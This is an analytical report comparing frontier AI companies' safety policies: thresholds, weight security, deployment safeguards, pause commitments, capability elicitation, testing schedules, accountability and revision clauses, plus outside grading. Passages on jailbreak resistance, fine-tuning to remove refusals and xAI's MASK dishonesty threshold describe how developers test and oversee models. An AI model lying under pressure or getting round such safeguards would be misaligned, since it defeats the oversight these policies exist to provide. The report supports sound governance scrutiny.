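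Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds bear directly on what society cares about, and a company that has committed to a limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself that whatever risk it has is acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company should first define the risk it will accept, then work out which capabilities would exceed that risk and which safeguards would bring it back down. In day-to-day decisions, it would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because it can test for those capabilities. Some rules also use compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations used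 in training. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

Judging by the published policies, companies have gone straight to the last step. Stelling and colleagues found none that states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither says what probability of such an event it would accept, so outsiders cannot work out whether a threshold is in the right place. Google DeepMind's new biological threshold refers to "expected harm", which means severity weighted by likelihood. But the company does not define "severe", so it has to estimate risk and still lacks a precise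 limit.

The Seoul Commitments allow companies to define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of deployment. xAI's limit on answered questions is a threshold for safeguards, so it probably satisfies the commitments. It doesn't fit METR's definition of a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do. METR nevertheless counted xAI as having a capability threshold in December, citing a sentence about the quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize". The case for leaving xAI out is stronger than it was in March, when the company at least had placeholders for scores on capability tests.

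### Security for the weights

Deployment safeguards protect only the copy of a model that the developer controls, so the policies also cover theft. Several of them draw on a May 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which grades security by the attackers it should defeat. METR summarises four of the levels in a footnote to its March edition:

- Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals.
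- Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities.
- Level 5 should stop most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority.

Google DeepMind attaches one of these levels to each of its thresholds for misuse and AI research. It adopts RAND's goals but leaves the concrete measures open because it expects them to change. It recommends level 2 for a model that reaches its threshold for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, and level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI research. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, but emphasises that the whole frontier AI field must adopt that level.

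This is clearer than most of the policies, and specific enough to criticise. By RAND's definitions, Google DeepMind would protect a model that gives dangerous help with biological weapons against opportunists, but not necessarily against an organised criminal group or a disloyal employee. Anthropic and Microsoft aim for protection closer to RAND's level 3. At level 3 of its own scale, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against attempts to steal weights by most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own staff, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Microsoft aims to withstand most cybercrime groups and insider threats once a model is high-risk in any category.

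The condition on level 4 makes some sense, because a government that wants such a model can steal it from whichever developer protects it worst, so one company's precautions would achieve little on their own. But Google DeepMind has not committed to reaching level 4 if its rivals do not, even for full automation of AI research, the capability that it thinks needs the strongest security.

Meta's commitment to security protections is weaker at its critical risk level than at its high level. At the high level, Meta limits access to a core research team and adds protections against hacking and exfiltration, with no qualification. At the critical level, it narrows access to a small number of experts but promises the protections only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Taken literally, this wording would let Meta decline to protect its most dangerous model because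 of cost. NVIDIA says only that when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, it will initially restrict access to essential personnel and ensure rigorous security protocols. It does not name attackers or levels, or say how long "initially" lasts.

Security level numbers are not comparable across companies. G42 also has four security levels, but its level 2 is meant to make it highly unlikely that state-sponsored groups, organised criminals or terrorists could obtain the weights, which is far more than RAND requires at level 2. Stelling and colleagues, whose organisation contributed to G42's framework, gave it 90 percent for its security targets, the highest score of any company. Yet G42's top two levels are nearly identical as METR quotes them. Both require security that resists concerted attempts with state support, and only level 3 mentions algorithmic secrets as well as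 weights.

A company can also describe its defences without saying whom they should stop. Amazon lists isolated networks, a named encryption standard and hardware tokens for staff, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the top score for security measures, 74 percent. An auditor could check whether Amazon has these things, but the excerpts do not establish whether they would stop a particular attacker. Google DeepMind's approach has the opposite weakness, because it says whom the defences should stop without describing them. METR counts both companies, along with Meta and NVIDIA, as having model weight security.

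### Safeguards on deployment

A company that wants to release a model above a threshold has to show that its safeguards work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and G42 each specify a different part of that task.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy lists seven things the company must show to establish that a model requiring level 3 protection can withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic must map the ways an attacker could misuse the system to catastrophic effect, and build several layers of defence so that one catches what another misses. Its red-teaming must demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The word "consistently" leaves room for an occasional leak. Anthropic must also be able to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, and must state in advance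 what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. The last two requirements concern users whom Anthropic trusts with weaker safeguards, for whom other controls must give equivalent assurance, and models that run on a partner's systems. An outside reviewer could ask Anthropic for each item on this list.

Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Its staff develop safeguards for the capability, test them and write the argument. An internal governance function must find the case adequate before any external deployment. The company will consider it adequate if the evidence suggests that the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm "to an acceptable level". The policy therefore specifies who decides and when, but the standard of proof depends on what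 that body considers acceptable.

In 2025, Google DeepMind extended this process to more deployments but weakened its commitment to updating the safety case. The review came before general release in version 2.0, and comes before any external deployment in version 3.0. For models that could accelerate AI research, it now also comes before large-scale use inside the company, where such models would mostly be used. Under version 2.0, the company would update the safety case after release through red-teaming and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, it "may" update the case if monitoring suggests a need.

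G42 specifies how strong the safeguards must be. Level 1 requires nothing new. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to use jailbreaks to get CBRN weapons advice reliably or to automate powerful cyberattacks. Level 3 safeguards must resist sophisticated attempts, and level 4 safeguards must resist concerted attempts with state support. G42 maps these levels to its capability thresholds, which makes its aims roughly clear, but it explains less about how it would prove it had met them. Level 4 may be impossible to meet for any model the public can use, in which case it would in practice forbid general release.

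None of the three attaches a number to the strength of the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues write that no company in their comparison specifies a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. This seems inconsistent with xAI's final text, whose limit of 1 in 20 is such a threshold. The limit is loose, since a user with twenty different restricted questions could expect almost one answer at the maximum permitted rate. It is also unclear from the passage METR quotes whether xAI runs the test with jailbreaks. Still, an outsider with access to the questions could determine whether xAI had met its standard, which is not true of Google DeepMind's "acceptable level".

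To meet METR's element, a policy only has to include measures to prevent the unauthorised use of a dangerous capability. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42 and xAI qualify, as does NVIDIA's, which includes a plan to restrict fine-tuning in one software tool.

### What happens when the safeguards are not ready

Microsoft's policy almost exactly matches METR's definitions of the two halting elements. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it commits to pausing both development and deployment until mitigation practices improve enough to address the risk. Microsoft itself judges whether mitigation is sufficient.

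G42's policy ties the response more closely to the failure. The company must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment protection, and pause further development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. This distinction matches METR's reasons for treating halting deployment and halting development as separate elements.

The beta version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to deploy only models that scored Medium or below after mitigation. The Version 2 passages that METR quotes under halting deployment describe a procedure instead. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or different conditions for release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, which may include "accepting any residual risks". In another Version 2 passage, which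 METR quotes under capability thresholds, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Read together, the passages leave the company's leadership to decide whether OpenAI has met that commitment. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment on development, where it will halt further work on a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

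Google DeepMind's policy no longer says that the company's response "may involve" putting work on hold. Version 3.0 lists circumstances, introduced with "for example", in which the company will regard a model's risk as acceptable for further development or deployment. One is that the weights have the recommended level of security. Failing that, the company may judge the security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A reader can infer that the company would stop if none of these conditions held, but the policy does not say so, and the list is open-ended. METR counted version 3.0 under both halting elements.

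The comparison with other developers' security is one of several such clauses. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI also allow themselves to take rivals' conduct into account. If another developer builds a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. If the leading developers all have such a clause, the least careful of them could set the standard for the rest, even though the clause makes some sense for each company on its own. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also made one of the firmest promises in the survey, which was to pause the training of any model comparable to one that needs level 3 security until it had that security in place. It changed its pause commitment in 2026.

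Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios in its framework and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but the promise has an unusual exception. Meta first pauses to investigate whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If it finds some, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again, which may put the model at a lower level. This could be sensible, since a model that removes one obstacle to a biological attack may leave others in place, but it also lets Meta revise a threshold after a model reaches it. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise also might not cover a model that gives the same dangerous help as a rival's.

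xAI has numbers in place of a promise. The answer rate of under 1 in 20 is one criterion for deployment. The other is a dishonesty rate of under 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which compares what a model says when someone asks it a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lies in 49 percent of cases would pass. METR coded these two criteria as a condition for halting deployment, presumably because a model that failed them would not meet xAI's standard for release. That is a fair inference, but in the quoted passages xAI does not say what it would do with a model that failed. Elsewhere in the framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, it says that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are material and unjustifiable.

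NVIDIA addresses halting development in a single sentence, which describes early detection of risks as key to its approach, along with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". NVIDIA does not specify there when a pause would be necessary or who would order one, or promise that anyone will. In March, METR did not quote this sentence and recorded NVIDIA as having no condition for halting development. In December, METR quoted it and recorded NVIDIA as having one. METR's totals count it the same as Microsoft's promise to pause and G42's rule on security.

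A stricter count would include only policies in which the company states a condition and says that it will stop when the condition holds. Of the eight policies that METR counted in December as providing for a halt to development, this would exclude Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, leaving six. Of the nine it counted as providing for a halt to deployment, it would exclude Google DeepMind's, xAI's and probably Naver's, which says only that the company "should" deploy systems whose safeguards have proven effective. That would also leave six, or seven with Magic's, which METR did not count although it promises not to deploy advanced coding models without sufficient protection.

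## Testing, accountability and revision clauses

A company can keep a promise to halt at a threshold only if it tests its models hard enough and often enough to notice when one crosses it, gets the results to someone with the authority to act, and doesn't change the rule when it becomes inconvenient. METR's other four elements cover these requirements. In December 2025, METR found accountability and updating clauses in all twelve policies, a testing schedule in nine, and a commitment to elicitation in only seven.

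### Finding the most a model can do

A test shows what a model did on one occasion, with the tools and instructions it had. METR describes several ways an attacker may get more out of it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on dangerous questions even if it can answer them, and someone could discover a jailbreak after release that gets it to answer. The testers may have withheld tools, such as code execution or web search. They may also have used a poor scaffold (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps) or allowed too little inference compute (the computing power a model uses while producing an answer). A customer, the developer, or a thief with a copy of the weights may later fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose.

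All of these errors lower the score, so a weak test will seldom raise a false alarm but can easily make a dangerous model appear safe.

To conclude that a model is below a threshold, Anthropic requires itself to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. It assumes that jailbreaks and theft of the weights are possible, so it tests versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At minimum, it fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. It promises only to "consider" the further gains an attacker could make with scaffolds, more fine-tuning and expert prompting.

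Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar aim. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. Because these techniques keep improving, it regards any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This is the most candid statement about the limits of testing in METR's excerpts, but its practical effect is unclear because OpenAI promises to take the uncertainty into account without specifying a safety margin. It relies mainly on automated tests and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can therefore reach that conclusion about a model whose capabilities the tests understated,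 unless OpenAI has set the scores low enough to allow for this.

OpenAI also narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned models. Under the beta framework, which METR quoted in March 2025, OpenAI would test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place, to see the "worst known case". In Version 2, OpenAI matches its testing effort to the access it expects people to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do before releasing the weights. That is reasonable for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy, a case Anthropic covers by assuming that theft is possible.

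Google DeepMind will "seek to equip" a model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations so that the tests are more likely to cover the systems people will probably build with it. This is an aim rather than a requirement, and it concerns likely products more than determined attackers. The passage METR quotes does not mention refusals or fine-tuning. METR gives Microsoft the same credit for a much stronger clause. Microsoft will fine-tune a model, or use prompts and scaffolds, to enhance the dangerous capability being tested, and will extrapolate to the resources that attackers would have. Amazon gives the least detail, promising "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of a model's abilities, which OpenAI believes no single round of testing can find.

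The five policies METR coded as lacking elicitation are those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The omission matters most for Magic and xAI, which rely heavily on test scores. Magic's testers could put the same model above or below the 50 percent threshold by changing how many attempts it gets or how long it can reason. xAI's limit is based on refusals, and METR found no commitment to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

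### When a company has to test again

A reassuring test result also becomes outdated as the model improves. OpenAI's beta framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. A compute trigger works well when better models come from larger training runs, but developers can also improve a finished model through post-training alone, using reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or better tools. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing Version 2, explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up.

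Suppose a company tests a model in January, finds it below every threshold, and then improves it only by post-training. The table compares what five of the policies would require.

| Company | What triggers a new test | What happens to the improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A gain on automated tests equivalent to fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods | A comprehensive assessment within about six months |
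| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | A review within three months, aimed at loss of control |
| Microsoft | During and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months | A preliminary check within six months, then a deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities |
| Magic | More than 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, or public release of a model beyond the coding frontier | Possibly nothing, if its coding score stays low |
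| OpenAI, Version 2 | A deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Automated tests before release, if OpenAI thinks the gain could matter |

Anthropic uses a six-month interval as one condition for further testing because it has no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A large gain might meet the other condition sooner, but someone would have to estimate how much additional effective compute would have produced the same score. If a model meets neither condition, Anthropic considers further testing unnecessary, although its Responsible Scaling Officer can still order a full assessment.

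The multiples seem closer when converted into time. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated, it quadruples in just under five months, so a developer on that trend would reach Anthropic's two triggers at around the same time. A sixfold increase takes about six months, so Naver's quarterly review would normally come first, and its sixfold trigger would matter only after a sudden jump. Naver suggests using compute as an indicator of performance, but this would understate gains from post-training.

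Naver has the shortest interval of the five, but it describes quarterly testing as a goal and does not commit to elicitation. If its tests are weak, all four in a year could repeat the same mistake. Microsoft tests every six months and designed its check to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. I expect that check to catch more in this example, even though Naver's would come sooner.

Magic's trigger leaves the largest gap. A model could become much better at biology without improving at coding, and a better scaffold could raise its coding score without another training run.

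OpenAI replaced its numerical trigger with judgement. Version 2 covers incremental updates that show unexpectedly significant increases in capability, but OpenAI can only learn of such an increase by testing the update in some way. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection has some support in a footnote to the policy, where OpenAI states that models it fine-tunes from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. But the policy does cover an existing model when OpenAI starts letting users fine-tune it.

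Google DeepMind handles this better in version 3.0 by using automated benchmarks, which take less work, to decide whether to carry out a further risk assessment. The end of a post-training run may trigger the benchmarks, and the company carries out the assessment if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

### Who is accountable

The accountability clauses that METR quotes cover who is responsible inside the company, how staff can report problems, what the company publishes, and what outsiders review.

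G42 puts a governance board in charge of its framework, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. The board reviews G42's most capable models for compliance, investigates reported breaches and passes serious ones to the company's executive leadership. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe to release to the chief scientist. Both companies leave the decision with management, but G42's arrangement seems better because several people look at the evidence and none of their titles suggests responsibility for building models. A chief scientist often has that responsibility and may end up judging their own work.

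OpenAI has more layers of oversight, but its chief executive or a designate makes the final decision on each deployment and also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also lets its leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its safety and security committee can demand information. Naver gives the final say to its board or a risk management committee. Magic's board receives quarterly reports on the policy's implementation and the models' benchmark scores.

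Employees are often the only people in a position to know that a company skipped a test. In the passages METR quotes, four companies describe protections or channels for staff who raise concerns:

- Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.
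- OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern, and undertakes to track and investigate possible breaches. Staff can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations.
- Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation.
- xAI refers to whistleblower protections for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

xAI's wording is much narrower than the others'. An employee who learned that the company had missed a scheduled evaluation might not be able to show an imminent threat. G42's board investigates reports of non-compliance, but the quoted passage does not explain how staff would make them.

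Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon promise to publish information about their evaluations. OpenAI includes its reasons for deploying a model, but may redact material to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic also makes a less common promise to periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance, and it will notify the US government when a model needs more than its level 2 protections. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments, but only if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

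These promises depend on which models a company considers frontier. Goldman and Kahn note that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the new framework, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models.

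Outside review can check whether a company followed its policy or whether the policy is adequate. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews Anthropic, but only on whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic completed a capability report before releasing a model without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. G42 commissions an annual external review of whether its framework is adequate by industry standards. That review could catch a badly chosen threshold, but only if the rest of the industry has chosen better ones.

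OpenAI's commitment to outside review became weaker in 2025. Under the beta, independent third parties would audit its evaluations at intervals set by the advisory group, either by reproducing the findings or by checking the methods. Version 2 commits OpenAI to working with outside testers only if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI makes both judgements, so it could release a model without outside testing and still comply. Version 2 keeps regular third-party audits of security controls, but replaces the beta's recommendation of at least yearly safety drills with continuous red-teaming. Anthropic still promises exercises for emergencies such as a severe jailbreak or a pause in training.

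METR counts twelve policies with accountability, which is too high by its own definition because that requires both internal and external oversight. In the passages METR quotes, Naver and NVIDIA describe only internal arrangements, and excluding them would lower the count to ten. METR had recorded NVIDIA's policy as lacking this element in March, and it cites the same document in December.

### Who can change the policy

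A company can escape any of these commitments by rewriting the policy. But it needs some freedom to revise, because thresholds set on early evidence may turn out to be wrong. In their 2023 proposal, METR's founders asked what would stop a developer from changing its policy in a hurry. The revision clauses address this concern mainly by specifying who approves a change and whether the company announces it publicly in advance.

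| Company | Who approves or reviews changes | Regular review | Notice promised in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board approves, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some directors | None specified | Public text updated before a change takes effect, with a change log |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designate approves, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse it | At least yearly | None |
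| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | At least yearly | None |
| Microsoft | The chief responsible AI officer reviews | Every six months | Where appropriate, published on adoption |
| G42 | Executive leadership approves, on the governance board's proposal | Yearly, by outsiders | None |
| Magic | The board approves changes to the benchmarks or threshold, with input from outside advisers | None specified | None |

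Anthropic has the strongest revision clause, since its management cannot change the policy alone and the company publishes changes before they take effect. But the clause sets no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could publish a change and apply it the same day. OpenAI promises no notice, and the person who decides whether to release a model can also approve changes to the release rules, subject to the board. By August 2026 the company was rewriting Version 2 of its policy, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

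Few of the companies commit to making their policies stricter. Magic says it may raise its benchmark threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Microsoft expects that scientific advances could lead to new requirements or make existing ones unnecessary. G42, however, commits to defining a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards if a model reaches an existing one.

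Amazon promises a yearly review but does not name an approver. Naver, Meta, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA say little beyond that they will update their policies. METR credited all six with the element on policy updates, although its definition calls for protocols detailing how updates will happen. The unanimous count for this element mostly shows that companies want to keep the right to revise their policies.

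### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's Version 2 also lets the company relax its safeguards without amending the policy. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then adjust the level of safeguards it requires for that capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred.
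- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can download a model that reliably explains how to make a known pathogen, a second company that refuses to give the same help prevents few additional attacks, and its filters may still obstruct legitimate biologists. The argument is weaker if the second company's model is more capable, or if the authorities could shut down the rival's service.

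Critics saw the clause as an invitation to lower standards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their account omits the conditions. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards but requires it to keep them stronger than the rival's. OpenAI says this requirement is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

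However, the conditions are weaker than they appear. OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it does not specify how much more protective than a rival's its safeguards must be, so a small improvement over a rival with almost no safeguards might be enough. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore the original requirements if the rival later fixes its system.

The promise to acknowledge adjustments publicly works only if there is a definite standard to adjust. AI Lab Watch's critique of Version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible than the beta's. But it argues that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If nobody outside OpenAI knows how strong the safeguards must be, the company could accept weaker ones without appearing to adjust anything. Coggins, Saeri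 and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices at all.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary deployment, it must consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The section on those assessments does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected its decision, or to show that its own safeguards remain stronger.

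## Other comparisons of the same policies, and what they graded

METR was not the first to list what these policies have in common. In July 2024, a month before METR's first edition, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, named four typical components:

- a description of the model capabilities that would require additional safety measures
- a commitment to test models for dangerous capabilities
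- a protocol for the safety measures the developer will take if it finds them
- a commitment to pause development and deployment if it cannot put those measures in place

The list is one sentence in a book chapter about how detailed AI regulation should be. Its examples are the three policies that METR later surveyed. The chapter predates the survey and so did not draw on it, but a footnote credits METR, and Paul Christiano in particular, with first developing this type of policy.

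### Three lists beside METR's

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a longer list, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, on 8 November 2024, according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The Forum drew on the Seoul Commitments, its members' published frameworks and advice from experts, and called the result "a preliminary consensus among member firms". Its five components are risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. For examples of how companies word them, the Forum refers readers to METR's survey.

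*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises current thinking on how to write an effective framework. It draws on governments and researchers as well as companies, so it could include practices that no company had adopted. It groups the practices into three areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

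The table sets these lists against METR's nine elements. The last column gives the area where each element fits best.

| METR's element | Schuett and colleagues, July 2024 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2024 | Buhl and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Listed | Listed, with risk thresholds as an alternative | Identification and assessment |
| Model weight security | Part of "safety measures" | An example of mitigation | Mitigation |
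| Deployment mitigations | Part of "safety measures" | An example of mitigation | Mitigation |
| Halting deployment | Listed, together with development | Listed, as "development or deployment" | Mitigation |
| Halting development | Listed, together with deployment | Listed, as "development or deployment" | Mitigation |
| Capability elicitation | Not listed | Not listed | Identification and assessment |
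| Evaluation frequency | Testing listed, but not its timing | Listed | Identification and assessment |
| Accountability | Not listed | Listed | Governance |
| Updating the policy | Not listed | Listed | Governance |

The Forum covers everything on METR's list except elicitation, which is also missing from the Seoul Commitments and the July 2024 list. Elicitation is therefore the most distinctive element on METR's list. A law or code that requires it was probably influenced by METR or by the companies' own policies, whereas thresholds, safeguards and pauses could have come from many other sources.

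The Forum also asks companies to explain why they chose their thresholds and to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate, neither of which has a row in METR's table.

METR claimed more agreement on threat models than the industry did. In November 2024, when METR's survey still named four shared threats, the Forum told companies to analyse risks from weapons and cyberattacks, and said there was no broad consensus yet on any further domains.

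The Forum was too optimistic about companies' commitments to halt. It wrote that every existing framework commits the company to action, such as restricting development and deployment, when effective safeguards are missing. Only a handful of frameworks existed then, and by March 2025 METR could find no conditions for halting in three of the twelve.

The lists overlap partly because they draw on the same few policies, and sometimes on one another. Still, by early 2025 anyone drafting a rule on frontier safety policies could choose from several similar outlines.

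### SaferAI's scores

A list of common elements does not provide the standard needed to grade policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, but did not apply them to the policies.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve policies that METR surveys, using criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries to frontier AI. Under this proposal, a company first sets the most risk it will accept, as Koessler and colleagues also recommend. It then chooses measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous and, for each sign, a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet. It explains why meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk below the limit, and it pauses if it cannot meet it.

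Stelling and colleagues turned this into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A policy gets 10 percent for barely acknowledging the point, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for meeting the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute the reasoning.

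Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, and no company reached 50 percent in any of the four groups. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would score 54 percent.

Some practices were missing almost everywhere:

- No company scored above 10 percent for a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already thought of.
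- All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent.
- All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only G42 had a formal management committee for risk.

Risk analysis and evaluation was the lowest group. Even the best provisions combined would score only 39 percent there, compared with 75 percent in governance, where the median was 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the governance scores reflect worse on the companies, because a company can appoint an audit team without waiting for any research.

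### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than written policies. The fourth edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The four indicators in that domain follow SaferAI's four groups, and SaferAI supplied the evidence for them, but the Institute's own panel of seven experts did the grading. Not every expert graded every domain. Those who graded a domain could weight its indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. The Index therefore offers a second opinion on the policies' quality while relying on SaferAI's view of what a good policy should contain.

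Only five of the nine companies had published a framework. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed, with a named officer in charge and some outside review. They marked OpenAI down because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels, but found no clear decision-maker and no audit. They found Meta strong on threat modelling but weak on chemical and biological risks. They thought xAI had some useful thresholds, but considered them "effectively non-binding" because nobody clearly had the authority to act on them.

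The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but each got a D-, partly for having safety teams. That is one step below xAI, which had published one, so the panel can give a published framework very little credit. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also had no framework, each got an F.

The reviewers, who had seen the policies as they stood in June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

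### Counts and grades side by side

The next table compares METR's count with the two sets of grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI changed their policies between METR's March edition and SaferAI's assessment, and the Institute graded even later versions.

| Company | Elements in METR's count, March 2025 (of 9) | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, frameworks grade |
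|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 8 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 5 | 16% | D |
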